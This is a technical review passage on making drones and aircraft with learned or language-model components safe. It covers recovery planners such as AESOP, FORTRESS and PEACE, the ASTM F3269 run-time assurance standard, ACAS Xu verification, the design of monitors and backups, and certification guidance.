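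| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Red box clear, familiar clutter on the ground | Landed on the red box |
| Another drone on the red box | Diverted to the blue box |
| Drones on both boxes | Flew to the holding zone |
| Unfamiliar keyboard on the ground | Slowed down, then landed on the red box |

These are the right responses, but Sinha and colleagues do not report the number of trials or the success rate. Motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position, so the flights did not test AESOP with poor satellite navigation. The drone also jumped slightly before landing on the blue box. The researchers attribute this to a blind spot in the motion capture and to the planner's model, which left out the extra lift that rotors produce near a surface.

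### A reachable landing place may be the wrong one

Sinha and colleagues prove that a drone that starts with at least one feasible recovery route will always have one. If the language model chooses one of the available recovery areas, the drone will reach it within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the model of the drone's motion is exact and that the drone can stay in the recovery area indefinitely. The second assumption holds if the drone lands, but a hovering drone can stay only until its battery runs low.

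The answer must also arrive within K steps. Sinha and colleagues chose the 4.3 s limit from 500 test queries, about 5% of which took longer. No answer was late in the real flights, but an operator making thousands of queries would see many late ones. The researchers leave the handling of late answers to future work. It would be sensible for the quadrotor to take a preset recovery route when the limit expires, since all the recovery routes are still open at that moment.

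The proof does not show that the language model judges the hazard correctly. If the model returns "continue" when the landing site is on fire, the drone resumes its normal route and lands in the fire without breaking any condition of the theorem. The 100% success rate doesn't measure the model's judgment either, because it counts flights that reached the area the model chose, whether or not the choice was right.

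Sinha and colleagues measured this judgement separately, using anomalies from the air taxi scenes:

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies recognised | Harmless anomalies treated as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |

The model on the real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would therefore have missed 18% of the dangerous anomalies in this test. The detector's errors add to these misses. If the detector catches 95% of dangerous scenes and the language model recognises 82% of those, the drone takes a recovery route in only 78% of the cases that need one.

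Those models are now old, but newer ones still make many mistakes on questions about drones. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) calculates overall scores from an earlier evaluation on UAVBench, a set of questions about drone scenarios. The best model scored 83.55%, and GPT-5 Chat scored 80.15%. The questions differ from AESOP's, so these scores do not measure progress since 2024, but they suggest that a language model's answer is too unreliable to be the only protection against a serious hazard.

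### FORTRESS: asking the slow questions before the alarm

AESOP assumes that its recovery areas stay safe, but a field that was empty before take-off may fill with people. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) raises this objection to recovery methods with fixed safe areas and instead uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to assess landing surfaces when an emergency begins. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to find hazards like crowds at possible landing sites. Planning the emergency path to a suitable site is a separate problem.

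Consulting a slow model after the emergency begins brings back the delay. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, avoid most of it by consulting the models during normal flight. Their system, FORTRESS, works as follows:

1. Engineers describe a general strategy, such as landing on empty, flat roofs.
2. A vision-language model marks suitable points in the camera image, and software converts them into positions in space and stores them.
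3. Another model lists likely failure modes, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
4. When a monitor raises an alarm, a planner searches for a path to a stored point that avoids places associated with these failures.

To identify those places, FORTRESS turns the description of each place and each failure mode into vectors and measures how far apart they are:

d = 1 − cosine similarity

FORTRESS treats the place as hazardous if d is below a threshold Δ. Ganai and colleagues set a separate Δ for each failure mode so that d exceeds Δ for most descriptions from safe operation. On a walking robot at a building site, FORTRESS accepted a person and a ladder separately but rejected a person on a ladder because that description was close to "worker injury". The stored safe data contained no such accident.

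For each path, the planner checks for collisions and finds the largest value of Δ − d over all places and failure modes. It accepts the path only if that value is zero or less. If no path passes, it tries another landing point or another strategy.

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the test as accepting a new fallback if it is not close to a known failure. A hazard unlike any known failure can therefore pass. FORTRESS generally became better at separating safe from unsafe drone scenes when Ganai and colleagues increased the number of failure modes from one to 50.

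### How fast and how accurate FORTRESS is

Ganai and colleagues timed each step on their drone:

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find landing points | Before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List failure modes | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Calibrate the thresholds | Before the alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s, depending on the model |
| Check descriptions for hazards | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
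| Plan a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

At 2 m/s, the drone flies about 2.6 m during the two steps after the alarm. If it ran every step in sequence after the alarm, it would fly at least 29 m. FORTRESS does not check during normal flight that the drone can still reach a stored point, whereas AESOP makes this check for its recovery areas. Combining the two methods would be sensible, because FORTRESS could find the landing points and AESOP's controller could keep them reachable.

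The accuracy results are less consistent than the speed results. The table compares three vector models with o3-mini, a language model that the researchers simply asked whether each scene was safe. Each figure averages the accuracy on safe scenes and the accuracy on unsafe scenes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test data | Voyage AI | Qwen2 | OpenAI | o3-mini, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
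| Synthetic boat scenes | 97% | 72% | 81% | 83% |
| Synthetic road scenes | 89% | 78% | 90% | 83% |
| Real scenes from the walking robot | 73% | 90% | 66% | 87% |

A different vector model scored best on each dataset and beat o3-mini there, but each of the three did worse than o3-mini on at least one dataset. An operator who chose the OpenAI vector model for its score on road scenes would have got poor results on the walking robot. Designers therefore need to test a vector model on real data from their own aircraft before relying on it. The main advantage of vector models over o3-mini is speed, since o3-mini took about 3.2 s to answer.

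In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on a roof in more than 90% of cases. In the other cases, no safe plan existed because every roof had something dangerous on it. Ganai and colleagues also tested a planner based on AESOP, to which they added FORTRESS's method of finding landing points. It avoided collisions but still went near hazards such as a rooftop party. Another planner kept 4 m away from every object, harmless or not, and often found no route.

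Ganai and colleagues describe one demonstration on the real drone, with five model buildings. One was on fire, one had a ladder and warning tape, and one had cars parked on the roof. The drone landed on the fourth, which had a roof garden. It rejected the fifth roof, which was empty, apparently because it was too close to a hazard. Motion capture supplied the drone's position, as in the AESOP flights.

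FORTRESS also comes with a proof that the drone will avoid every marked hazard and reach its goal, provided it never strays more than a known distance from its planned path. The planner must also widen each hazard by slightly more than that distance and use short steps. For example, if the drone can stray 0.2 m and the goal has a radius of 0.5 m, each step must be shorter than 0.3 m. The size of the hazards sets a similar limit on step length. The proof doesn't cover hazards that FORTRESS fails to mark, such as a burning roof that it classifies as safe.

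### Newer ways to handle a late answer

*Fly0* (2026), which lets drones follow written instructions, handles the delay with fixed time limits on its real aircraft. The drone keeps flying towards its last confirmed target for up to 4 s, then hovers if no new one is available. If the service that interprets the instructions is unavailable for more than 10 s, the drone returns home or begins an assisted landing. These time limits cover the late answers that AESOP's theorem excludes.

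*Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) describes a simulated drone that sends a picture to a vision-language model, then flies back to where it took the picture before acting on the answer. The best model took 5.67 s on average to answer and 8.36 s at worst, so at 2 m/s the drone might have to fly back about 17 m. Flying back returns the drone to the place the answer was based on, but the scene may have changed in the meantime.

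Forecasting further ahead can also make a vehicle slower. In *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), a car's language model chooses between possible futures that other software has prepared. Longer forecasts let the car tolerate longer delays, but its speed fell from 73.4 to 50.0 km/h. It had no collisions at any of the five settings.

The language model may also become unnecessary once it has supplied enough examples. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) turns a language model's decisions about recovering from failures into a decision tree, a series of simple tests that engineers can inspect. Without the language model, the final tree made the right choice in 18 or 19 of 20 new layouts. Hand-written rules did equally well, but reaching the goal took about a tenth less time with the tree. Twenty layouts are too few to establish reliability, but a fixed tree is easier to verify than a language model and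 needs no internet connection.

### PEACE: checking a plan against fixed limits

A language model can also plan the whole mission, but its mistakes are then harder to contain than a wrong choice from a short list. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone planner that restricts the model's plan to a list of permitted commands. For example, the model turns the request "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters" into `takeoff(5)` and `forward(3)`. Conventional software carries out the commands in order and consults the model again only if one fails.

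A separate safety layer checks every movement command against an altitude range and a geofence. If a requested altitude is outside the range, the layer changes it to the nearest permitted value. If a command would take the quadrotor across the geofence, the layer cancels it and reports the failure so that the model can produce a new plan. The checks involve only geometry, so engineers can verify them without analysing the language model.

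Uysal and colleagues wrote 108 requests for a simulated drone, including eight that tried to break the safety limits. They report the types of failure but no success rates:

- The language model produced plans that broke the required format or a mission rule. The software caught these and either stopped or asked for a new plan.
- The drone could not find the requested object, or its position was too uncertain. After a long run of such observations, the search plans became useless.
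- The safety layer blocked a command that would have broken a limit. This was the intended response, but it could make the mission fail.

In missions with several steps, an unnoticed failure in one step could spoil the later ones. If an obstacle appears during the mission, PEACE makes a new plan only if the obstacle causes a command to fail. PEACE was not designed to judge anomalies, so it would need a monitor like AESOP's to respond to a blocked landing pad.

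Changing an altitude without reconsidering the rest of the plan could create a hazard. Suppose the plan is to climb to 60 m and fly forward over a 50 m building, but the altitude limit is 40 m. The safety layer reduces the climb to 40 m, and the next command sends the drone into the wall. The reduced climb and the forward flight both pass the altitude and geofence checks, which don't cover buildings. It would be safer to cancel the climb and ask for a new plan, as PEACE already does at the geofence, and to add a separate check for obstacles.

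## The ASTM F3269 standard and what must be verified

PEACE puts a few verifiable checks around a planner that engineers cannot verify. The standards body ASTM first published requirements for this kind of design in 2017, as F3269. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It lets a designer use a function that lacks the usual development evidence, such as a neural network or a component from the car industry, if other, assured parts keep the aircraft safe. A part is assured if there is enough evidence that its developers worked with the necessary rigour.

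### Four assured parts around an untrusted one

Designers who follow F3269 must build and assure four parts:

| Part | What it does | What designers must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other assured parts use them | It tests all data for consistency and reports their accuracy and delay |
| Monitor | Watches the untrusted function, the aircraft or both | It detects that the aircraft is about to leave its safe state and selects one source of commands |
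| Switch | Connects the selected source | It obeys only the monitor |
| Backup controller | Keeps the aircraft within its limits | It uses only assured data and has a command ready when the monitor selects it |

The untrusted function can only propose commands. It cannot operate the switch or send data directly to the backup. If the monitor examines the function's output, that output first passes through the input manager, which rejects impossible or inconsistent values, such as a heading of 400° or a position that jumps 200 m in one second when the aircraft is flying at 20 m/s. The input manager could still accept a wrong position that changes smoothly.

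These rules separate the data, but a network that shares a processor with the monitor could still disable the monitor by using up processor time. ASTM recommends partitioning, which can prevent this, but the standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software. Designers therefore have to show separately that the monitor keeps running whatever the network does.

In F3269, ASTM recommends but does not require that designers prevent chattering and set an acceptable rate of false alarms. Designers would be wise to treat both as requirements if a pilot can switch the protection off.

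### Coverage and timing

Designers must work out the conditions in which the protection works, which ASTM calls coverage. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the conditions in which each backup works, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, then:

coverage = (R₁ or R₂ or …) and (M₁ or M₂ or …)

Suppose a delivery drone has one monitor that works above 30 m, another that works below 40 m, and a backup that can hover safely between 10 m and 120 m. Together the monitors cover every height, but the drone is protected only between 10 m and 120 m, where the backup also works. The learned controller is not allowed to fly the last 10 m of a delivery unless the designers add a backup that works there.

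The formula can mislead designers who apply it too loosely. For example, at some height, the only monitor might detect sideways errors while the only backup corrects descent errors. Both sets would include that height, but the aircraft would have no protection against either error. Nagarajan and colleagues use a more careful condition, which requires that the monitor be able to trigger a suitable backup.

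F3269 uses two limits. Crossing the inner limit triggers the backup, and crossing the outer one means the protection has failed. In the earlier example of a drone flying towards a boundary, the outer limit was the boundary and the inner one was 62 m before it. Designers must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, including the time to choose and start a backup. If starting the backup took another 0.4 s, the drone would fly 8 m further and the inner limit would have to be 70 m before the boundary.

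The backup must keep the aircraft inside the outer limit, but it doesn't have to return the aircraft to the inner one. An aircraft that abandons its mission and circles under backup control until somebody takes over still meets the standard. Designers must also ensure that switching between controllers does not cause a harmful jolt, and that the system detects and handles failures of its assured parts.

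### What regulators accept

Developers who use run-time assurance still need design-time assurance for the monitor, switch, backup and input manager, but they need less evidence for the network. ASTM also intends run-time assurance to let them update the network after certification with few changes to the approval.

F3269 is an industry standard, so following it does not certify an aircraft. When ASTM wrote the current edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. An FAA software specialist contributed an example to the standard, but that does not commit the agency to accepting a design. Nagarajan and colleagues expect applicants to agree with the regulator on which system they will use the standard to bound. They also describe how run-time assurance could be used in Europe's "specific" category of drone operations, where requirements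 depend on a risk assessment of the mission. It could enforce a height or area limit that the assessment relies on.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist a person. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) noted that this guidance did not yet support highly critical functions. EASA extended it in 2024 to systems that work in a team with a person, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed AI rules for aviation. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The roadmap sets a direction for this work but does not specify what evidence an applicant must provide.

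SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), outlined what a standard would need. The committee's development guidelines have two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set a publication target of June 2026.

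The supporting information for ED-324 will take longer. EUROCAE lists it as a draft due in mid-2027, along with a separate analysis of reinforcement learning, the method that produced the drone separation policies. Regulators must also decide whether to accept the guidelines as a way of meeting their rules. An applicant with a safety-critical network should therefore expect to negotiate case by case which evidence is needed.

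Developers can choose among three strategies, or combine them:

| Strategy | What engineers must verify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the network | That its outputs meet a precise specification | Few tasks have such a specification, and large networks are hard to analyse |
| Bound the network at run time | The monitor, switch, backup and their data | Interventions reduce performance, and some hazards have no reliable monitor |
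| Keep learning out of critical functions | Conventional software | The aircraft may lack abilities such as finding a runway in an image |

### Verifying the network: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early version stored its turn advice in a table of about 2 GB, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network takes in the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

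This is a favourable case for verification. Goodloe points out that engineers already know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write precise specifications for it. They can then try to prove a statement of this form:

for every input x in a region D, the output f(x) has property φ

For example, D might contain every situation where an intruder is close and approaching from the left, and φ might require the network to advise a strong right turn. A proof covers every input in D, not just the ones sampled in testing.

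In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool for such proofs. Each of the 300 internal units in an ACAS Xu network either outputs zero or passes on its input. If the state of every unit is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and tries both states of a unit only when necessary. If it shows that no such input exists, the property is proved.

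Reluplex proved several properties of the networks, found violations of others and timed out on some checks. Each proof covered one network's advice at one moment, so the proofs did not show that a series of advisories would keep two moving aircraft apart.

Bak and Tran examined that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found starting positions from which the aircraft collided. The result applies to the early research networks, not to every version of ACAS Xu, but it shows that an aircraft can be unsafe even when its network satisfies sensible properties.

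Fenn and colleagues describe a later design that combines networks with a lookup table. The table takes over where developers know the networks perform poorly, and formal verification shows that the networks and table agree elsewhere. The design fixes known weaknesses, but every part still needs the full level of assurance. Since the table must be correct, Fenn and colleagues ask whether the networks are worth having. In this case they are, because the networks save a lot of memory and power.

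This approach is much harder to apply to vision. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the taxiing network described by Asaadi and colleagues has more than two million. There is also no specification of a runway, and a tool that could handle the larger network would not supply one.

### Leaving learning out

Developers can avoid these problems by using conventional software for critical functions, as Garmin apparently did for choosing an airport and Dong and colleagues did for diverting drones. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), from a group that includes Airbus, Thales and Safran, reports that developers have used machine learning only where the benefits seemed worth the added risk.

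The group analysed only supervised learning that ends before a system enters service, as a reasonable first step towards certification. This excludes networks that keep learning in flight, like the one on NASA's F-15B, and policies trained by trial and error. Goodloe similarly advises developers to focus on systems they can specify precisely.

This is good advice where conventional software does the job well, as a tree search does for diversions. There, a network would have to offer a large benefit to justify the extra work. The case for the advice is weaker in perception. Autoland, for instance, cannot detect a vehicle on the runway, and leaving out a learned camera system avoids that system's errors but does not remove this hazard.

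Developers can also keep a learned component in an advisory role. AESOP's language model, for example, only chooses among preset recovery areas. But that choice becomes critical if one of the areas may be on fire, so developers still need to check the model even if they call it an adviser.

### A proof that ignores how the controller works

The NASA proof by Slagel and colleagues treats the untrusted controller as a black box. It would apply even to a controller that picked its commands at random, provided that the drone's speed stayed within a known limit and the monitor checked often enough. Engineers can use the proof to calculate how often the monitor must check.

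In the earlier case of an intruder approaching head-on, the backup moves the drone sideways while it continues forwards. The monitor must leave the untrusted controller in charge only if the gap is greater than:

D + 2V × (τ + √(2D/A))

- D is the required separation.
- V is the maximum speed of each aircraft.
- τ is the longest time between checks.
- A is the drone's sideways acceleration, so √(2D/A) is the time it needs to move sideways by D.

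With D = 50 m, V = 20 m/s and A = 4 m/s², the sideways move takes 5 s. If the drone's sensor detects intruders at a range r, the longest permissible time between checks is therefore (r − 50)/40 − 5 seconds:

| Detection range | Longest time between checks |
|---|---|
| 300 m | 1.25 s |
| 270 m | 0.5 s |
| 254 m | 0.1 s |
| 250 m or less | No sensor rate is fast enough |

With a sensor range of 270 m, the drone must check at least twice a second. If processing each reading takes 0.2 s, only 0.3 s remains between checks. With a range of 250 m or less, the drone would have to fly more slowly or move sideways faster. Calculating this early could keep a developer from buying a faster sensor when the problem is range.

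In another example, a drone follows a leader and brakes if it gets too close. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that the time between checks must not exceed the difference between the maximum and minimum speeds divided by the braking rate. For speeds of 10 to 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the limit is 2.5 s.

The formula for the safe gap in this example appears to contain a misprint. With one check per second, the gap can shrink by 10 m before the follower brakes and by another 12.5 m while it slows to the leader's speed, so the follower needs 22.5 m beyond the required separation. The printed formula gives only 10.5 m because it counts the second before braking as braking time. Slagel and colleagues have published their proof files, so engineers can look up the condition used in the machine-checked proof.

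The proofs also cover a rule for returning control to the untrusted controller. One version shows that the aircraft stays safe after control returns. Another shows that the backup can bring the aircraft back to a state where the untrusted controller may resume, but not that it always does.

The models leave out wind and assume that the monitor reads the true positions. Each model also covers only the hazard in its example, so a drone that moves sideways to avoid an intruder could hit a building. A proof of safety also does not measure performance. The drone separation filter with a guarantee reduced close encounters less than input correction, which had no guarantee.

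### The monitor may need the highest assurance level

Civil aviation grades critical functions from level A, the most demanding, to level E. The level sets how rigorously engineers must develop a part and is separate from its permitted failure rate. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and backup need the same level that the untrusted function would need on its own. If an error by the network could destroy the aircraft, the monitor and backup must both meet level A.

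Fenn and colleagues add that, under current practice, a function with level A protection must still meet at least level C. This is a serious obstacle because there is no agreed way to show that a network meets any particular level. Developers may also claim the reduction from level A to level C only once, so if a separate system has already lowered an autopilot's requirement, a monitor inside the autopilot cannot lower it again.

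The requirement for some evidence about the network makes sense. If the network makes dangerous errors at a rate λ, the monitor misses a fraction m of them, and the backup fails in a fraction b of the cases it receives, the remaining rate is:

λ × (m + (1 − m) × b)

Suppose the network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup each fail once in 1,000 errors. The aircraft then has about two unprotected errors per million hours. To reach one per billion hours, the monitor and backup together could fail only once in a million errors. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million independent trials without a failure. If the network made only one dangerous error in 100,000 hours, the monitor and backup together could fail once in 10,000 errors, and about 30,000 such trials would be enough.

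Run-time assurance is therefore most convincing when the network is already good and the monitor's task is simple. ASTM lets the safety assessment set the required assurance level, so a small drone over empty land may need a much lower one. On a passenger aircraft, a monitor that misses 80% of errors, as the best single runway monitor did in Dario and colleagues' tests, would contribute very little.

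### A learned monitor, or one with the same bad data

Many monitors for out-of-distribution inputs are themselves learned, as are two of the runway monitors. Fenn and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fully describe the conditions in which a vision system should work. Even a complete description would not help with an ordinary-looking image that misleads the network.

The best reply is to monitor something simpler, such as the aircraft's position, as Collins Aerospace did in its taxiing demonstration. This does not work for every hazard. If the danger is a person on the landing pad, the monitor has to detect that person.

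A simple monitor can still fail if it uses the same faulty sensor as the function it checks. If satellite navigation places a drone 40 m inside its boundary when it is really 10 m outside, both the network and the geofence monitor will use a position that appears safe. Fenn and colleagues describe a design with separate sensors for the monitor. They also cite an objection from Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the main system to have better sensors and processing than the monitor, and would have the monitor build a model of the surroundings from the main system's inputs.

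Whether the monitor should have its own sensors depends on the hazard. Separate sensors protect against a shared fault, but a cheap camera may miss a thin wire that the main camera can see. For a geofence, independence seems more important, because even a modest second position source could reveal a 50 m error. For obstacle detection, the monitor may need to use the main camera, and then the designers must explain how they would detect a fault in it.

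F3269's consistency checks can catch a sudden jump in a shared position reading, but they could miss a drift of 0.5 m/s, which adds up to 30 m in a minute. Comparing the reading with an independent position source would reveal the drift.

### Other ways to arrange the parts

Fenn and colleagues compare several alternatives to the full arrangement in F3269:

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What remains unsolved |
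|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Nothing | Suitable only where the safety requirements are minimal |
| Monitor without a backup | Wrong outputs, which the monitor disconnects | The aircraft loses the function |
| Backup without a monitor | Loss of the network's output | The network must detect its own errors |
| Replace uncertain values with worst-case ones | Estimates that the network marks as uncertain | Confident errors pass |
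| Enlarge the boxes around detected objects | Boxes that do not cover the whole object | Missed objects have no box |
| Use conventional software for some inputs | Known weaknesses of the network | The checks that choose between them must be correct |

Using worst-case values resembles the input correction for drones with poor satellite navigation. Some designs would also relax the safety margin when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues consider this unlikely to be acceptable for highly critical functions, because aviation designers keep margins for conditions they cannot foresee. The system would also have to judge the risk correctly, which may require the same perception it is meant to check.

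The amount a box must be widened to guarantee that it covers an object's full width can be calculated exactly. If the overlap between the box and the object's true outline is at least 70% of the total area they cover, the object can extend past either side of the box by at most 1/0.7 − 1, or 43%, of the box's width. Widening the box by that much on both sides therefore covers the object's full width. The larger box may make an aircraft avoid empty space, and the guarantee holds only if the overlap in flight is as good as it was in development.

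Most of these arrangements solve only part of the problem, so Fenn and colleagues expect designers to combine them. For instance, a landing system could enlarge its boxes and use a second sensor to look for missed objects. Each addition creates more timing and switching behaviour to verify, and the protection could become as complicated as the network.

### When the safety system itself fails

When an automatic system on an aircraft fails, a person usually takes over. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, describe existing safety arguments as relying on automation transferring authority to a human. F3269 follows this approach in its example of a learning autopilot, where a conventional backup protects against the autopilot and the pilot can disconnect the system or take the controls.

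*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A safety filter changes the network's commands to prevent a collision or a breach of the geofence. The wingman, either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, would represent an uncrewed aircraft but carry a safety pilot.

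The researchers listed the commands and messages that pass between the parts and considered what could happen if one was wrong, missing, early, late or of the wrong duration. If an error stops the filter from correcting a dangerous command, the filter must alert the safety pilot and send an error signal to a control selector, which automatically gives the pilot control. The pilot then follows a contingency plan.

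Switching without waiting for the pilot's approval is sensible so close to another aircraft. If the wingman is 100 ft from the lead and closing at 10 ft/s, a pilot who needs 2 s to take effective control still has 80 ft left. At 50 ft/s, the wingman would reach the lead in those 2 s. Training encourages the network to close at less than 10 ft/s between 300 ft and 100 ft, but the filter doesn't enforce this limit, so the researchers require that the safety pilot know it isn't enforced.

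The automatic handover depends on the filter detecting its own failure. If the filter calculates the wrong distance and reports no error, the selector will keep passing the filter's commands to the aircraft. A separate monitor can also give the pilot control, but it checks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, not the distance to the lead. The pilot would therefore have to notice the danger by looking outside.

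A bad position report from the lead could cause this kind of failure because the network and the filter both use it. Hobbs and colleagues require both aircraft to check that the reported values are reasonable. The safety pilot's view is a better independent check, and the test is planned for daylight and good weather. Hobbs and colleagues also want the network to keep the wingman at or below the lead's altitude when the two are close, so the pilot can see the lead.

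The analysis also showed that, before the handover stage, the filter might have no safe command available if the test engineer switched on the network too close to the lead or the geofence. The researchers added a check of the starting position before activation. This corresponds to the first condition in the NASA proof, that the aircraft must start in an acceptable state.

The protections can also interfere with each other. A sharp turn to avoid the lead aircraft might exceed the separate monitor's limits, causing the monitor to hand control to the pilot mid-turn. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work within those limits, but they do not specify how much margin this needs.

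An operational wingman would have no safety pilot. The system could alert the lead's pilot or a ground operator, but neither could reliably take over within 2 s. The selector would need to hand control to another automatic backup, preferably one that can move away from the lead without using the position report that caused the filter's error.
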